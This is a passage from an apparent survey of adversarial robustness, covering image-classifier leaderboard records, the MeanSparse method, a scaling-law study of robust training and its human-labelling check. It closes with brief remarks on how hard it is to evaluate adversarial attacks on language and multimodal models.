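| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 27.6% (2019) | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The ImageNet budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large but slow, and the best network still misclassifies a quarter of the images after changes of at most eight brightness levels. The records are old, since the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

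All four record holders use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies an adversarially trained network without retraining it. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker might exploit but keeps large ones. On CIFAR-10, the record is 1.6 points higher than the score of an earlier network with the same design, WideResNet-94-16. Because the replacement step is flat near the average, it can also hide gradients, so how much of this small gain is real depends on how well the attack handles that step.

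### Can more data and larger networks finish the job?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues introduced the earlier WideResNet-94-16 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It reached 73.7% after training on 500 million samples, most of them artificial images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first on CIFAR-10, probably because the ranking comes from an older copy of the leaderboard.

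Bartoldson's group wanted to know how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, using image generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

- Loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not depend on their size, though better artificial images lower both B and E. The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, did about one point better.

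It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited artificial images as good as real ones. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. These predictions extrapolate far from results for one type of network on one dataset, and they don't account for better training methods.

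Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed what the image shows. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of these 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

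A successful attack proves a weakness only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate either number precisely, and the attack targeted the network, not people. Even a generous correction leaves the network 17 points below people.

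### Problems that are harder to score

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that current evaluations are too coarse, because average accuracy over a test set is a poor measure of robustness on the most vulnerable inputs. It proposes adding special test cases, called canaries, during training to probe the worst case.

The attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that methods for comparing attacks haven't kept up with the attacks, and offers a continuously updated ranking. The strength of an attack also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. If a company uses a weak attack to show that its system complies, the test provides very little evidence that the system is robust.

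Attacking an image classifier is at least a well-defined problem, with a fixed perturbation budget, ε, and one correct label. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that research on large language models has neither, and that its problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, so there is no obvious equivalent of ε. Whether the answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, so two laboratories can attack the same model and disagree about whether they succeeded.

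For models that combine images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice against the relevant attacks. Adversarial training has held up best under adaptive attacks, but it takes a great deal of computation for large models and protects poorly against types of change that weren't included in the training.
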